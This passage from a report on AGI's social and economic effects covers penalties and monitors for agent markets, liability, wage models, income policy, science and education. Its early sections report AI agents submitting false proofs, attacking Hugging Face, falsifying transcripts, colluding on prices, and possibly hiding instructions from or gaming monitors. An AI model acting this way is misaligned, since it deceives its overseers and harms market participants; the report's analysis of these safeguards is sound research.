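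Suppose *G* = 1 and *L* = 4. The threshold is 1/5, so cheating is profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. At 10%, a cheat expects to gain 0.9 and lose 0.4, for a profit of 0.5. At 30%, it expects to gain 0.7 and lose 1.2, for a loss of 0.5. If a market catches only 5% of cheats, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter cheating, and many honest small businesses couldn't afford to deposit that much.

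False accusations make this worse. Suppose the market also wrongly punishes 5% of honest agents. An honest agent now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the threshold rises from 20% to 24%. Raising the penalty won't fully compensate for a poor detector, because it also falls on honest agents who are wrongly punished.

The formula partly explains the result of DeepMind's experiment. The threatened punishment for a false proof was zero credit, so an agent that couldn't find a real proof had almost nothing to lose. When *L* is near zero, cheating is worthwhile unless detection is nearly certain. By this reasoning, every agent that noticed the exploit should have used it, but 24 of the 38 refused.

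There are several reasons why agents may not respond to incentives as the formula assumes:

- The agent's owner loses the money. This changes the agent's behaviour only if the owner retrains or replaces it, or if the agent already tries to avoid costing its owner money.
- Agents can be wrong about *p*, or decide, like DeepMind's converts, that a warning is a bluff.
- Agents can try to reduce *p*, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to falsify their transcripts.
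- Agents may imitate one another. Anderson reproduces reasoning in which one of OpenAI's agents justified continuing the attack on Hugging Face with the words "peers doing it".
- Copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If 1,000 copies cheat at once, the penalties may exceed everything their owner has, and further penalties then deter nobody.

The formula therefore probably describes owners better than agents. A company that stands to lose a large bond will test its agents more carefully and stop using the ones that cheat. This incentive is useful but slow, and it can't prevent the first serious offence. It also doesn't replace the baseline layer, which requires agents to be reasonably safe before they enter the market.

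### Can AI monitors be trusted?

People can't review millions of transactions, so *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight. AI monitors watch everything and flag what looks suspicious. Automated judges can freeze an account or transaction briefly while they collect evidence. Human experts decide the cases that are new, complicated or very important. If a market had a million transactions a day and the monitors flagged 0.1% of them, the judges would get 1,000 cases. If they settled 95% of those, the experts would decide the remaining 50, which a small team could manage.

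Monitors might side with the agents they watch, even without conspiring with them. Baronchelli describes a study in which agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents might similarly treat their behaviour as normal. An agent could also hide instructions in its work for the monitor that judges it.

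Tomašev and colleagues want independent organisations to supply the judges and test them strictly. Human overseers could also plant known violations among the real transactions and count how many the monitors report. If a monitor missed 30 out of 100, its owners would know that it was failing, though perhaps not whether it was colluding or incompetent. The method is weaker against monitors that can recognise a planted case.

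Another proposal is to keep the monitors' exact triggers secret. If agents know that 1,000 messages a minute will set off a circuit breaker, they may send 999. Financial auditors keep some of their tests secret for the same reason. But secrecy can give agents a reason to attack, as it did at Hugging Face. A market should probably publish its prohibitions and penalties and keep secret only which transactions it will check, so that agents have less to learn by breaking in.

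### Who answers when a group of agents causes harm?

The simplest legal case is an agent that acts within its owner's instructions. Baronchelli compares this to Thomas Hobbes's account of representation in *Leviathan*, where someone who authorises another to make an agreement is bound by it. If Alice's agent buys $40,000 of shares under its $50,000 limit, Alice has to pay for them.

Responsibility is harder to assign when something goes wrong in a system that combines models, tools and permissions from different suppliers. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible causes. The table merges two of them and suggests who might reasonably be held responsible for each, although the law may differ by country.

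| What went wrong | Who might answer |
|---|---|
| The underlying model was faulty | The model's developer |
| The software around the model was faulty | The company that built or runs the agent |
| The user's request was malicious or contained false information | The user |
| Another agent hacked the system | The attacking agent's owner |
| The safeguards failed | Whoever supplied or operated them |
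| Harm arose from interactions among agents | Nobody obvious |

Investigators can use such a table only if they know what happened. All three papers therefore call for tamper-proof records of who delegated what to whom, since without them each supplier could blame another.

For the last row, Tomašev and colleagues look to company law. If a bank's staff jointly defraud a customer, the customer can sue the bank without proving which employee did what. The law could similarly treat a coordinated group of agents as one entity. This idea draws on work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that some groups have goals of their own. In a conversation published in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Franklin and List discussed how the idea might apply to swarms.

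The comparison works well for a team of agents run by one company, which can answer for the whole team. Neely reaches a similar conclusion from the institute's essay on societies of agents. He suggests that boards ask who would find out first if such a system changed its own configuration.

Treating a group of agents like a company works badly when the agents have different owners and have only just started interacting. A company has money, directors and an address, while a temporary group of agents may have none of these. If trading agents from a dozen banks caused a crash, for example, the banks would not be one firm, and making each liable for all the losses would seem unfair to the smallest.

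Compulsory insurance is a better answer in such cases. Every owner would pay into a fund that compensates victims without anyone first having to prove who was at fault. Insurers could charge more for agents that sell quickly in a falling market, which would give banks a reason to change them, and could refuse to cover agents without basic controls. However, insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and there are few records of harm by groups of agents so far.

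Lawmakers should also avoid blaming whoever is closest to a failure. A clerk who must approve 500 transactions an hour gets about seven seconds for each, too little to check them meaningfully. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against putting people into a delegation chain just to absorb liability. The company that set the clerk's workload should be held responsible for the result.

### Agents outside the market

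Rules can put the agents that follow them at a disadvantage, as happens to the obedient fishing boats Bariach describes. He expects any shared environment to include some agents that have gone rogue and others whose owners never intended them to follow the rules. If a supervised market is slow and expensive, owners may trade elsewhere.

The market can encourage agents to join by giving members access to payment systems, reliable partners and a way to settle disputes. *Virtual Agent Economies* also raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Shops would then probably ask agents for identification before selling to them, to avoid a fine.

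These measures work against agents that need somebody to trade with, but do little against an agent that breaks in and takes what it wants, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Dealing with that requires ordinary computer security and the laboratories' own controls on their agents. A well-run market could help afterwards by making stolen goods harder to sell.

### Who would control the market?

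Somebody has to run the register of identities, appoint the judges and operate the circuit breakers. Whoever does so could shut down a competitor's agents or ignore complaints about their own. Tomašev and colleagues call this the risk of capture, and point out that a company, a government or a powerful group of agents might take over the controls.

Baronchelli expects power to end up with a few large platforms. Each would govern its own agents strictly, but nobody would be able to settle disputes across platforms. If your agent on one platform lost your deposit to an agent on another, and each platform found that its own agent had followed the rules, you would have nobody to appeal to. He also notes that people authorise individual bargains but not the prices and customs that emerge from thousands of them, so someone harmed by a custom may have nobody to complain to.

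He would divide the powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. One organisation might keep the register, while another judged disputes and a third heard appeals. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* takes the same approach to agent economies. It also calls for checking which of the four layers have working protocols and which exist only as principles.

Separate institutions are slower, which matters when a crash can unfold in minutes. The market's operator could reasonably be allowed to pause trading immediately, but only for a short time, such as an hour. An independent body would have to approve any extension. The operator could then stop an emergency without being able to exclude a competitor for long.

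### What has been tested on real agents?

Hardly any of these safeguards have been tried with AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues write in *Distributional AGI Safety* that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice. Circuit breakers and deposits have long been used in human markets, but they may not work as well for AI agents, which can copy themselves and make thousands of decisions a second.

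Some experiments have tested parts of the proposals. In one, Project Deal, agents negotiated real sales for people without human intervention. The experiment is good evidence that agent markets are feasible and that differences between agents lead to unequal results, but the published results reveal little about whether rules can restrain a dishonest agent.

In Anthropic's test with 45 agents that looked for security flaws, the agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The arbiter resembles the judges in the DeepMind proposals. However, the experiment mainly measured how many flaws the team found, so it didn't show whether the arbiter would have resisted agents that tried to deceive it.

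In one experiment, Baronchelli and his colleagues had agents play a game that rewarded each agent for choosing the same name as its partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had that preference individually. Inspecting the agents one at a time would have missed this preference, which supports monitoring the whole market.

*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilot schemes with a narrow purpose, such as managing a university campus's energy, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. These would be more realistic than a laboratory game, and a mistake would do limited harm. Their operators should instruct some agents to cheat, because they can't tell whether the safeguards work if every agent is honest.

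A cheaper first step would be to repeat DeepMind's experiment with real penalties. Researchers could fine agents four credits each time they are caught cheating, tell them how often proofs would be checked, and check 10% of proofs in one run, 20% in another and 40% in a third. If agents respond to incentives as the formula assumes, cheating should be common at 10% and rare at 40%. If the checking rate made no difference, markets for agents would have to rely much less on fines and more on keeping unsafe agents out.

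## What would AGI do to jobs, wages and firms?

AI has improved very quickly, but most jobs and companies have changed much less. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that this is in large part because AI agents are still bad at working together. Benchmarks usually compare one AI agent with one person, so they don't test how well agents work together.

The mathematics is in a working paper by the same three economists and researchers, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). They stress that its results are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts. They start from three differences between AI and what came before it:

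- Anyone can copy an AI model for the cost of the computing power, whereas skilled people are scarce.
- People are good at different things, whereas copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses.
- AI agents can work directly with one another, so a firm might need no people at all. Earlier machines always had to operate inside human firms.

### Why firms stop growing

The model separates competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). The paper's main example is an economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. All twelve specialists score 0.75 for coordination. The other two people are coordinators, who score 1 at each task but 0.97 for coordination.

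If *c* is a team's average coding skill and *w* its average writing skill, its competence is:

- *L* = 2 / (1/*c* + 1/*w*)

This kind of average is low whenever either skill is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". It explains how a team of people can beat an AI that is better than any of them alone.

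For a firm with *m* workers and average coordination *k*, the paper then assumes:

- Output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*k* − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of coordinating. As long as *k* is below 1, this cost rises with every new member, so output per worker peaks at a certain size:

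- Best size = 1.75/(1 − *k*) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, the best team size is six. A balanced team of six specialists makes 13.8 units per person, and merging two such teams would reduce this to 13.2. Adding a coordinator to each team raises average coordination to 0.78 and the best size to seven. Doubling everyone's competence would double output, but firms would be no larger because competence doesn't appear in the formula for size.

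This is one answer to the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why one giant firm doesn't employ everybody. People have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and have their own careers to look after. Copies of an AI model might avoid these problems because they can pass on their entire working state and pursue the same objective. The best firm size rises to 34 workers at coordination of 0.95 and to 174 at 0.99. Once coordination reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker.

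### What happens to the fourteen workers

The paper defines four levels of AI. Minimal AGI at least matches the average person working alone in competence and coordination, but it doesn't beat the best people at every task and its coordination is below 1. This is a much lower standard than the institute's own definition of AGI. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at every task, and supercooperative AI has coordination above 1. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is both supercompetent and supercooperative.

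The table gives the paper's results for one example of each. Wages are shown as multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI, and anyone who leaves production can get 0.25 times that cost elsewhere.

| Level of AI | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
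| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Minimal AGI cuts specialists' pay by 30% without eliminating any jobs. An AI firm of about seven copies makes 4.95 units per copy, so each unit costs it about 0.20. Competition lowers the market price from 0.30 to 0.20. A balanced human team stays in business because it makes 13.8 units per person, nearly three times as much as each AI copy. But its output sells for a third less, so its members are paid less.

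This is the reasoning behind one of the two main conclusions that Imas draws, that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. A worker who earns far more than they could get elsewhere has a long way to fall before they leave or their firm closes. (The other conclusion is that people should track coordination between agents more closely.)

When AI becomes supercompetent, the coordinators earn more than the specialists, even though they are the worst in the economy at both coding and writing. They now work alongside AI, and only about 0.08 of a coordinator's wage of 0.48 comes from doing those tasks themselves. The other 0.39 or so comes from making the AI copies around them more productive.

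Supercooperative AI removes that advantage, and about half of the coordinators' work disappears. It also removes the limit on the size of firms. With coordination of 1.60, a very large AI firm could double its output at only about 54% more cost, so one giant firm ends up supplying all of a large enough market. Human firms survive in the example's smaller market, where a giant firm would have too few customers. If coordination keeps improving, firms eventually shrink again, because fewer agents can make everything people want to buy.

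Imas and colleagues acknowledge that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over in practice.

The specialists keep their jobs even under ASI because they are cheap enough to be worth hiring. However, their wage of 0.27 is barely above the 0.25 they could get elsewhere, and the paper considers only AI that has just reached this level. A slightly better AI might put them out of work too. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar long-run result with a different model. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources required to do a worker's job, so the price of computing power limits what an employer will pay.

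One possible exception is work whose value depends on a person doing it. *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the economists mention care, education and live experiences as areas where spending might go. This is plausible, but people have often chosen the cheaper machine-made version, and most of the music they hear, for example, is now recorded.

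### Gradual and sudden job losses

Jobs can disappear slowly or all at once, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. Imas and colleagues show this by raising what workers could get elsewhere from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of an AI copy.

In one case, a single firm employs both specialists and AI. As the AI's task skills improve from 3 to about 3.3, with its coordination staying at 0.96, the firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker).

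In the other case, people and AI end up in separate firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4, below the human teams' 5, but its coordination improves from 0.80. At first all twelve specialists keep their jobs, but their wage falls from 1.14 towards 1. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.852, AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and employment falls from twelve to zero. The AI's task skills never changed, so a benchmark of coding or writing would not have predicted the job losses.

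The claim that wages move first also doesn't hold in the case with a mixed firm. The specialists there already earn the least they would accept, so their pay can't fall and the firm cuts jobs instead. The claim therefore applies mainly to workers who earn a good deal more than they would from their next best option.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The wage figures leave out falling prices, so they look more alarming than they should. Before AI, a specialist's wage of 4.15 bought 13.8 units of what the firms make. After minimal AGI, the lower wage buys 14.4 units, because the price has fallen slightly more than pay has. Even a wage of 0.39 buys roughly 14 units. How much worse off specialists are depends on what else they need. If AI makes software almost free but rent stays the same, a 90% pay cut means rent takes up ten times as much of a specialist's pay.

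How far pay falls under minimal AGI depends heavily on the paper's assumption that there is only one type of AI. Suppose firms could rent one model with the coders' skills and another with the writers', both with coordination of 0.78. By the paper's formulas, a team combining both models would cut the cost of each unit from 0.20 to about 0.07, and a specialist's pay would fall to about 0.94 instead of 2.90. Specialists would still keep their jobs, because they could get only 0.25 elsewhere. Developers already sell models and tools with different strengths, and the idea that AGI could arrive as a society of agents depends on such differences, so people's advantage from combining their skills may not last long.

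The size of that advantage also depends on how specialised people are. If coders scored 6 and 4 instead of 9 and 1, working with writers would raise their competence only from 4.8 to 5. According to 新智元, the researchers tested 100 people in six areas, including mathematics, science and culture, and found that a score in one area barely predicted scores in the others. Pairs chosen for complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. These results are encouraging for the theory, but the weak link between scores is a little surprising and should be tested in a larger study, since psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

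Finally, the model assumes that wages adjust freely, people's skills stay fixed and every firm breaks even, including the giant AI firm, because a competitor could replace it if it charged too much. Consumers therefore get most of the benefit through lower prices. If a real company of that size could keep competitors out, its owners might keep much of the benefit, and the case for redistribution would be stronger than the model implies.

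### What had happened to jobs and pay by late 2026

Imas and colleagues review several labour-market studies, which together suggest that AI has had a small overall effect so far. Chatbots had hardly changed average earnings or hours, and only 3% to 7% of the time they saved turned into higher pay. But much of that evidence predates the wide use of AI agents.

Junior workers fared worse than senior ones, which the averages don't show. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of junior staff fell by between 7.7% and 19%, mainly because companies hired fewer of them, and starting wages fell by 4.2%. Jobs and pay for senior staff held steady or rose. This fits the model reasonably well, because entry-level workers' skills are the closest to what AI can do, while experienced people are often valued for directing others.

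The evidence fits the prediction about timing less well. Employment of junior workers seems to have fallen more than their pay, perhaps because employers can leave a post empty more easily than they can cut salaries. The model doesn't include the difficulty of cutting pay. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies, and other causes, such as higher interest rates, may also have reduced junior hiring.

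Freelancers were hit harder, with the number of jobs and earnings falling on online freelance platforms after generative AI arrived. People on these platforms mostly work alone, and coordination matters little. Startups built around AI also employ 25% fewer people than similar startups of the same age, as one would expect if AI has become more competent without coordinating better. But the share of managers at these startups is also roughly 15% smaller, which doesn't fit well with the idea that coordination is becoming the scarce skill. Perhaps their other employees now manage AI agents without being called managers.

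None of this tests the model's most dramatic prediction, a sudden change when coordination passes 1. In the model, a large firm's output grows roughly as *m* to the power of its coordination. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.48 to 0.68 for teams of AI agents, which means that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. The estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner, so it probably understates what teams are worth. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring coordination for each new generation of models, with the same computing power for every copy, and tracking how much firms spend on AI compared with their payroll. Both measurements would be cheap and would give some warning of a sudden change.

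*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on unemployment. In its model, which the Anthropic Institute published, workers who lose their jobs to AI must search for work in other occupations. With modest progress, AI raises US unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

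The economy would also be growing by 15% a year in that scenario. At that rate, total labour income would return to its starting level in about two years, even at the lower share. But that would not help people without jobs. The two models therefore point to different problems: lower pay for people in work and a long job search for people out of work. A good policy has to deal with both.

### Judging policies for an uncertain future

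Jacobs and Imas believe that society already has the tools to shape the outcome. In their essay for the institute, they judge eleven policies on these criteria:

- welfare and resilience: whether people have enough to live on and can cope with shocks;
- agency and democratic empowerment: whether people keep some control over their lives and over politics;
- feasibility and implementation: whether a government could realistically introduce and run the policy;
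- durability across scenarios: whether it would still work if AI turned out to be much more or less disruptive than expected.

The criterion of agency is easy to overlook. Workers have political influence partly because they can strike. If AI could do their jobs, they would lose this influence, and a monthly payment from the government wouldn't restore it.

A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, is broader than the essay and uses a different method, in which several AI agents evaluate 24 interventions in employment, welfare and taxation. The scenarios range from mild disruption to a hypothetical economy without human labour. The paper recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Its stated aims are to protect consumers' welfare and spread the gains from technology, whereas the essay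 makes democratic power a criterion in its own right.

In decision theory, regret is the difference between how well a policy does and how well the best policy for that situation would have done. The scores in this example are invented:

| Policy | Score if disruption is mild | Score if disruption is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Same payment to everyone | 3 | 9 | 5 |
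| Negative income tax | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Retraining is the best choice if disruption is mild, and a universal payment is best if it is severe. The negative income tax is never the best here, but it is only one point behind in either case. Choosing it to limit regret is sensible when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the scenarios. If severe disruption is very unlikely, though, this approach could mean paying a lot for protection that people never need.

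### How a negative income tax works

Under a negative income tax, the government pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a taper of 50%, the payment is $12,000 minus half of what the person earns.

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
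| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

Unlike unemployment benefit, this scheme also helps people who keep their jobs but lose pay, which the model predicts for minimal AGI. If someone's earnings fell from $20,000 to $14,000, their payment would rise from $2,000 to $5,000, so their total income would fall by $3,000 instead of $6,000. The scheme would also expand without a new law in a sudden crisis like the one in the model.

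But the tax would protect people against poverty much better than against a fall in their standard of living. Many of the people whose pay falls first would get nothing. A specialist who earned $60,000 and took a 30% cut would still earn $42,000, far too much to qualify. If their pay fell by as much as it does under supercompetent AI, to about $5,700, they would receive $9,150, for a total of less than $15,000.

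Lowering the taper is expensive. At 25%, people would keep more of each extra dollar they earned, but payments would stop only at $48,000, and many more people would qualify. The taper also comes on top of other taxes, so a worker who faces a 50% taper and a 20% income tax keeps only 30 cents of an extra dollar.

The greatest difficulty is paying for it when disruption is severe, because more people would qualify just as taxable wages fell. Governments would then have to rely more on taxing profits, consumption or perhaps computing power, but the companies that own the most computing power can often move it abroad.

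### Shared ownership of capital

A rival proposal is to give everyone a share of the capital, for example through a public fund that owns part of the companies that profit from AI. Alaska has a similar fund, built from oil revenue, that pays residents a yearly dividend, though the dividend has always been far too small to live on.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share would fall, leaving capital with about 55% of national income. In an economy that produces $100,000 per adult, a fund that owned a tenth of all capital would then receive about $5,500 for each adult. To pay everyone $12,000, it would need to own about 22%. Acquiring that much would take decades of saving or a very large transfer from existing owners, so shared ownership is not very feasible if AI advances quickly.

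It has two advantages over a negative income tax. The income grows as AI takes over more of the economy, and people may find it easier to defend property they own than a benefit that a new government could cut. That should give them more agency, at least if they have some control over the fund. A fund run by ministers could give the government enormous power over companies.

The two proposals can work together. A negative income tax could begin soon, at relatively little cost if disruption stayed mild, while the government gradually built a fund that could pay for it later. This order also fits a phased strategy. If AI companies make only ordinary profits, as the model assumes, the fund would bring in much less, but goods would be cheaper, so the guaranteed income would buy more.

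### Should AI agents score economic policies?

Evaluating 24 policies against, for example, four criteria in five scenarios would take 480 judgements. AI agents can make all of these in an afternoon, and other researchers can rerun the evaluation with different assumptions. That makes the method useful for exploring a question and finding options that people had overlooked.

Agreement between the agents is weak evidence that they are right. If they run on the same model, they share its blind spots, as copies do in Imas's own theory of firms. Suppose each of 25 agents typically misjudges a policy by 2 points out of 10. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by only 0.4 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be off by about 1.4 points, and adding a thousand more agents would barely reduce that. An error of that size could easily change which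 policy ranked first.

Language models also learn about policies from what people have written. Economists have written favourably about the negative income tax for decades, so a model may rate it highly because of its reputation. Nobody can check the scores against real outcomes, because the severe scenarios haven't happened in any country.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Google would pay some of the taxes that such a study might recommend. The result may still be right, since a negative income tax does well in the simple calculations above, which don't depend on any AI's opinion. But researchers could make the scores much more credible by hiding the policies' names from the agents, using models from several companies, and asking human economists with different political views to score the same policies independently.

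## What could AGI change in science, education and ideas of a good life?

People could gain or lose more than income from AGI. The institute's other priorities include scientific discovery, education, the sharing of AI's benefits between countries, and what people would live for if they no longer had to work. The evidence is uneven, since researchers have already measured how scientists use AI but nobody has seen a society in which most people don't need a job.

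### Time saved in research

Google DeepMind's interest in science is much older than the institute. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reported in *A new golden age of discovery* that one in three postdocs (early-career researchers) used language models to help with literature reviews, coding and editing. Kohli (2026), who set up Google DeepMind's AI for Science programme, expects agents to change research far more.

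The institute's essay on science is titled *Bending the Curve of Discovery*. To bend that curve, AI would have to cause a lasting rise in the rate of scientific discovery. Saving scientists some time is a much smaller achievement, but it is easier to measure.

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech tried to measure it in a separate study, *AI in Science: Early Insights*. They examined 15 million interactions with Gemini and 2,690 specialised models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, and gives these results from the survey:

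| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time saved with AI | About 7 hours a week |
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research | 44% |
| Growing backlog of untested hypotheses | 41% |
| More than 10% of the saved time goes on checking AI's output | 88% |
| More than a quarter of the saved time goes on checking | Nearly half |
| AI encourages safer projects in the researcher's own work | About half |

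A researcher who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking the AI's output still gains more than five hours. That is a lot if the estimates are right, but they are the researchers' own, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

Checking takes longer in some fields than in others. A computer scientist can review the code, while a biologist may need a laboratory experiment. Codreanu therefore expects discovery to speed up most in computational fields, where researchers can test a hypothesis entirely on a computer, though they still need computing power and good data. He doesn't expect better models to eliminate the work of checking, because clinical tests, replication and expert judgement are central to science.

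Simple arithmetic shows why the slow steps matter so much. If AI speeds up a fraction *s* of a project by a factor of *k*, the whole project speeds up by:

- 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

A project might need 30 weeks of reading, planning and analysis and 70 weeks of experiments. If AI did the reading, planning and analysis ten times faster, the project would take 73 weeks instead of 100, so it would be only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI did that work instantly, the experiments would still take 70 weeks.

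More hypotheses don't help much either, unless scientists can tell which ones to test. A laboratory that tests eight hypotheses a year, of which a quarter turn out to be right, makes two discoveries. If AI raises its supply of hypotheses from ten a year to forty, it still makes two discoveries, and its backlog grows by 32 a year instead of two. If AI also helped it choose better, so that half of the eight were right, it would make four. Codreanu is optimistic that AI could score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog.

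Google DeepMind gives an encouraging example in an essay on the validation bottleneck. Its Co-Scientist agent gave a researcher an insight that would have saved his team years, apparently without having seen the team's work. The researcher could recognise the insight as good because his team had already done the slow experimental work. Somebody would still have to do the experiments to test a completely new idea.

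The pull towards safer projects is probably the best reason to doubt that the time AI saves will lead to many more important discoveries. Most of the researchers said AI had also made their fields more ambitious and their research agendas broader, and AI could be having both effects. It makes borrowing a method from another discipline easier, but it presumably helps most with projects that resemble earlier ones. If thousands of scientists choose those projects, science could produce many more papers without a similar increase in important discoveries.

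### Solving a problem without understanding it

Progress in mathematics doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, so the field may show early what happens when AI can do most of the work. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

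Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the difference. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, and very little depends on whether this is true. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s mattered mostly because it established a deep connection between elliptic curves and modular forms, two kinds of object that had seemed unrelated. Mathematicians would have learned much less if an oracle had only confirmed that the theorem was true.

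Until recently, hardly anyone could solve such a hard problem without understanding something new, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. AI weakens that connection because its proofs may be valid, unlike the false ones in DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents, without helping people understand why a result is true.

But the medallists' argument has limits. People can study an AI's proof, and some proofs will contain ideas worth having. Even a proof that explains little can save others from spending years trying to prove a false conjecture. The damage is likely to be greatest when results arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, or when students stop working on hard problems because they expect a machine to solve them first.

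Understanding also matters less for some other goals of science. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without understanding well how they work, and patients were right to want them. But medicine needs understanding too, because a doctor who knows why a drug works can better predict whom it might harm.

*Beyond Navier-Stokes* (Bowne-Anderson, 2026) connects AI's mathematical breakthroughs with both corporate power and human understanding. A company that owns the best model can decide which questions the model works on. Famous problems make better publicity than obscure ones, even when the obscure ones would teach mathematicians more.

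### Education

Education is also supposed to produce understanding, but it still seems to be the gap in the institute's work. When the institute published Genewein's essay on superintelligence on 19 November, its website sorted essays into six subject categories, none of which was education.

In 2025 Google published a randomised trial of AI tutoring with Eedi, a British platform for learning mathematics. The trial involved 165 students at five UK secondary schools and compared human tutors with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. All tutoring took place by text chat. An expert tutor read each message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the student saw it.

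The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most one or two characters. Students who had worked with LearnLM later solved new problems on subsequent topics 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with human tutors alone. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and Google and Eedi described it as exploratory.

It also compared a human tutor with a human tutor who had AI to help, so it doesn't show what LearnLM would achieve by itself. Nearly a quarter of the drafts needed larger changes. If those drafts had been spread randomly across conversations, about 7% of conversations with ten messages from the tutor would have needed no larger changes (0.764¹⁰). Some of the changes may have been matters of taste, but others may have prevented a student from learning something wrong. Supervision also costs money, and AI tutoring is attractive mainly because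 most families can't afford human tutors. The saving would therefore depend on how many conversations one person can supervise at once.

AI can also make students look better while they learn less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found this in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The medallists' point applies here too, since a correct practice answer was no longer good evidence that the student understood the problem.

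These studies take the curriculum for granted, but AGI might force schools to reconsider it. Children will no longer need to learn algebra for work if machines do those jobs more cheaply, but they will still have reason to learn it so that they can understand the world and judge what an AI tells them, and that reason may even become stronger. Schools could reasonably teach much the same subjects for this different purpose, but their exams, which mostly reward correct answers, would have to change substantially. The institute is well placed to work on this question because it studies AGI, and it is surprising that it hasn't begun.

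### Sharing the benefits between countries

A cheap and reliable tutor would be most valuable where teachers are scarce, but people in those places may be the last to get one. Agreeing that everyone should benefit from AI is much easier than deciding what anyone should give up to make that happen. The institute discusses the wider subject of sharing AI's benefits in an essay called *The case for global benefit from AI*.

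*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a separate paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways to share:

- Share resources for AI, such as computing power or data.
- Expand access to AI systems.
- Transfer some of the money that AI earns, or some of the economic growth it causes.

Sharing resources would give a country the most independence. With its own computing power, for example, it could train a model in languages that American companies neglect. But the same chips could also train a model for cyberattacks, and the paper warns that some forms of benefit sharing could raise security concerns and increase certain global risks.

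Access is safer for the provider, which can refuse harmful requests and stop the service if somebody abuses it. It is less secure for recipients, because the company or its government could withdraw the service during a dispute. Access also won't help the more than two billion people who don't use the internet, unless somebody pays for electricity and connections first.

Money lets people decide for themselves what they need, which may be clean water rather than a chatbot. But a transfer of $10 billion a year, though among the world's larger aid programmes, would give each of the billion poorest people only $10. The money could do more good if governments spent it on something cheap and effective, such as vaccines.

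Any of these plans also needs a funder with a reason to pay for it. The paper suggests that powerful governments, such as the US government, may support sharing to advance their own economic and security interests. That makes sharing more likely, but these donors would then favour their allies and countries that might otherwise buy from a competitor, which might not include the poorest countries.

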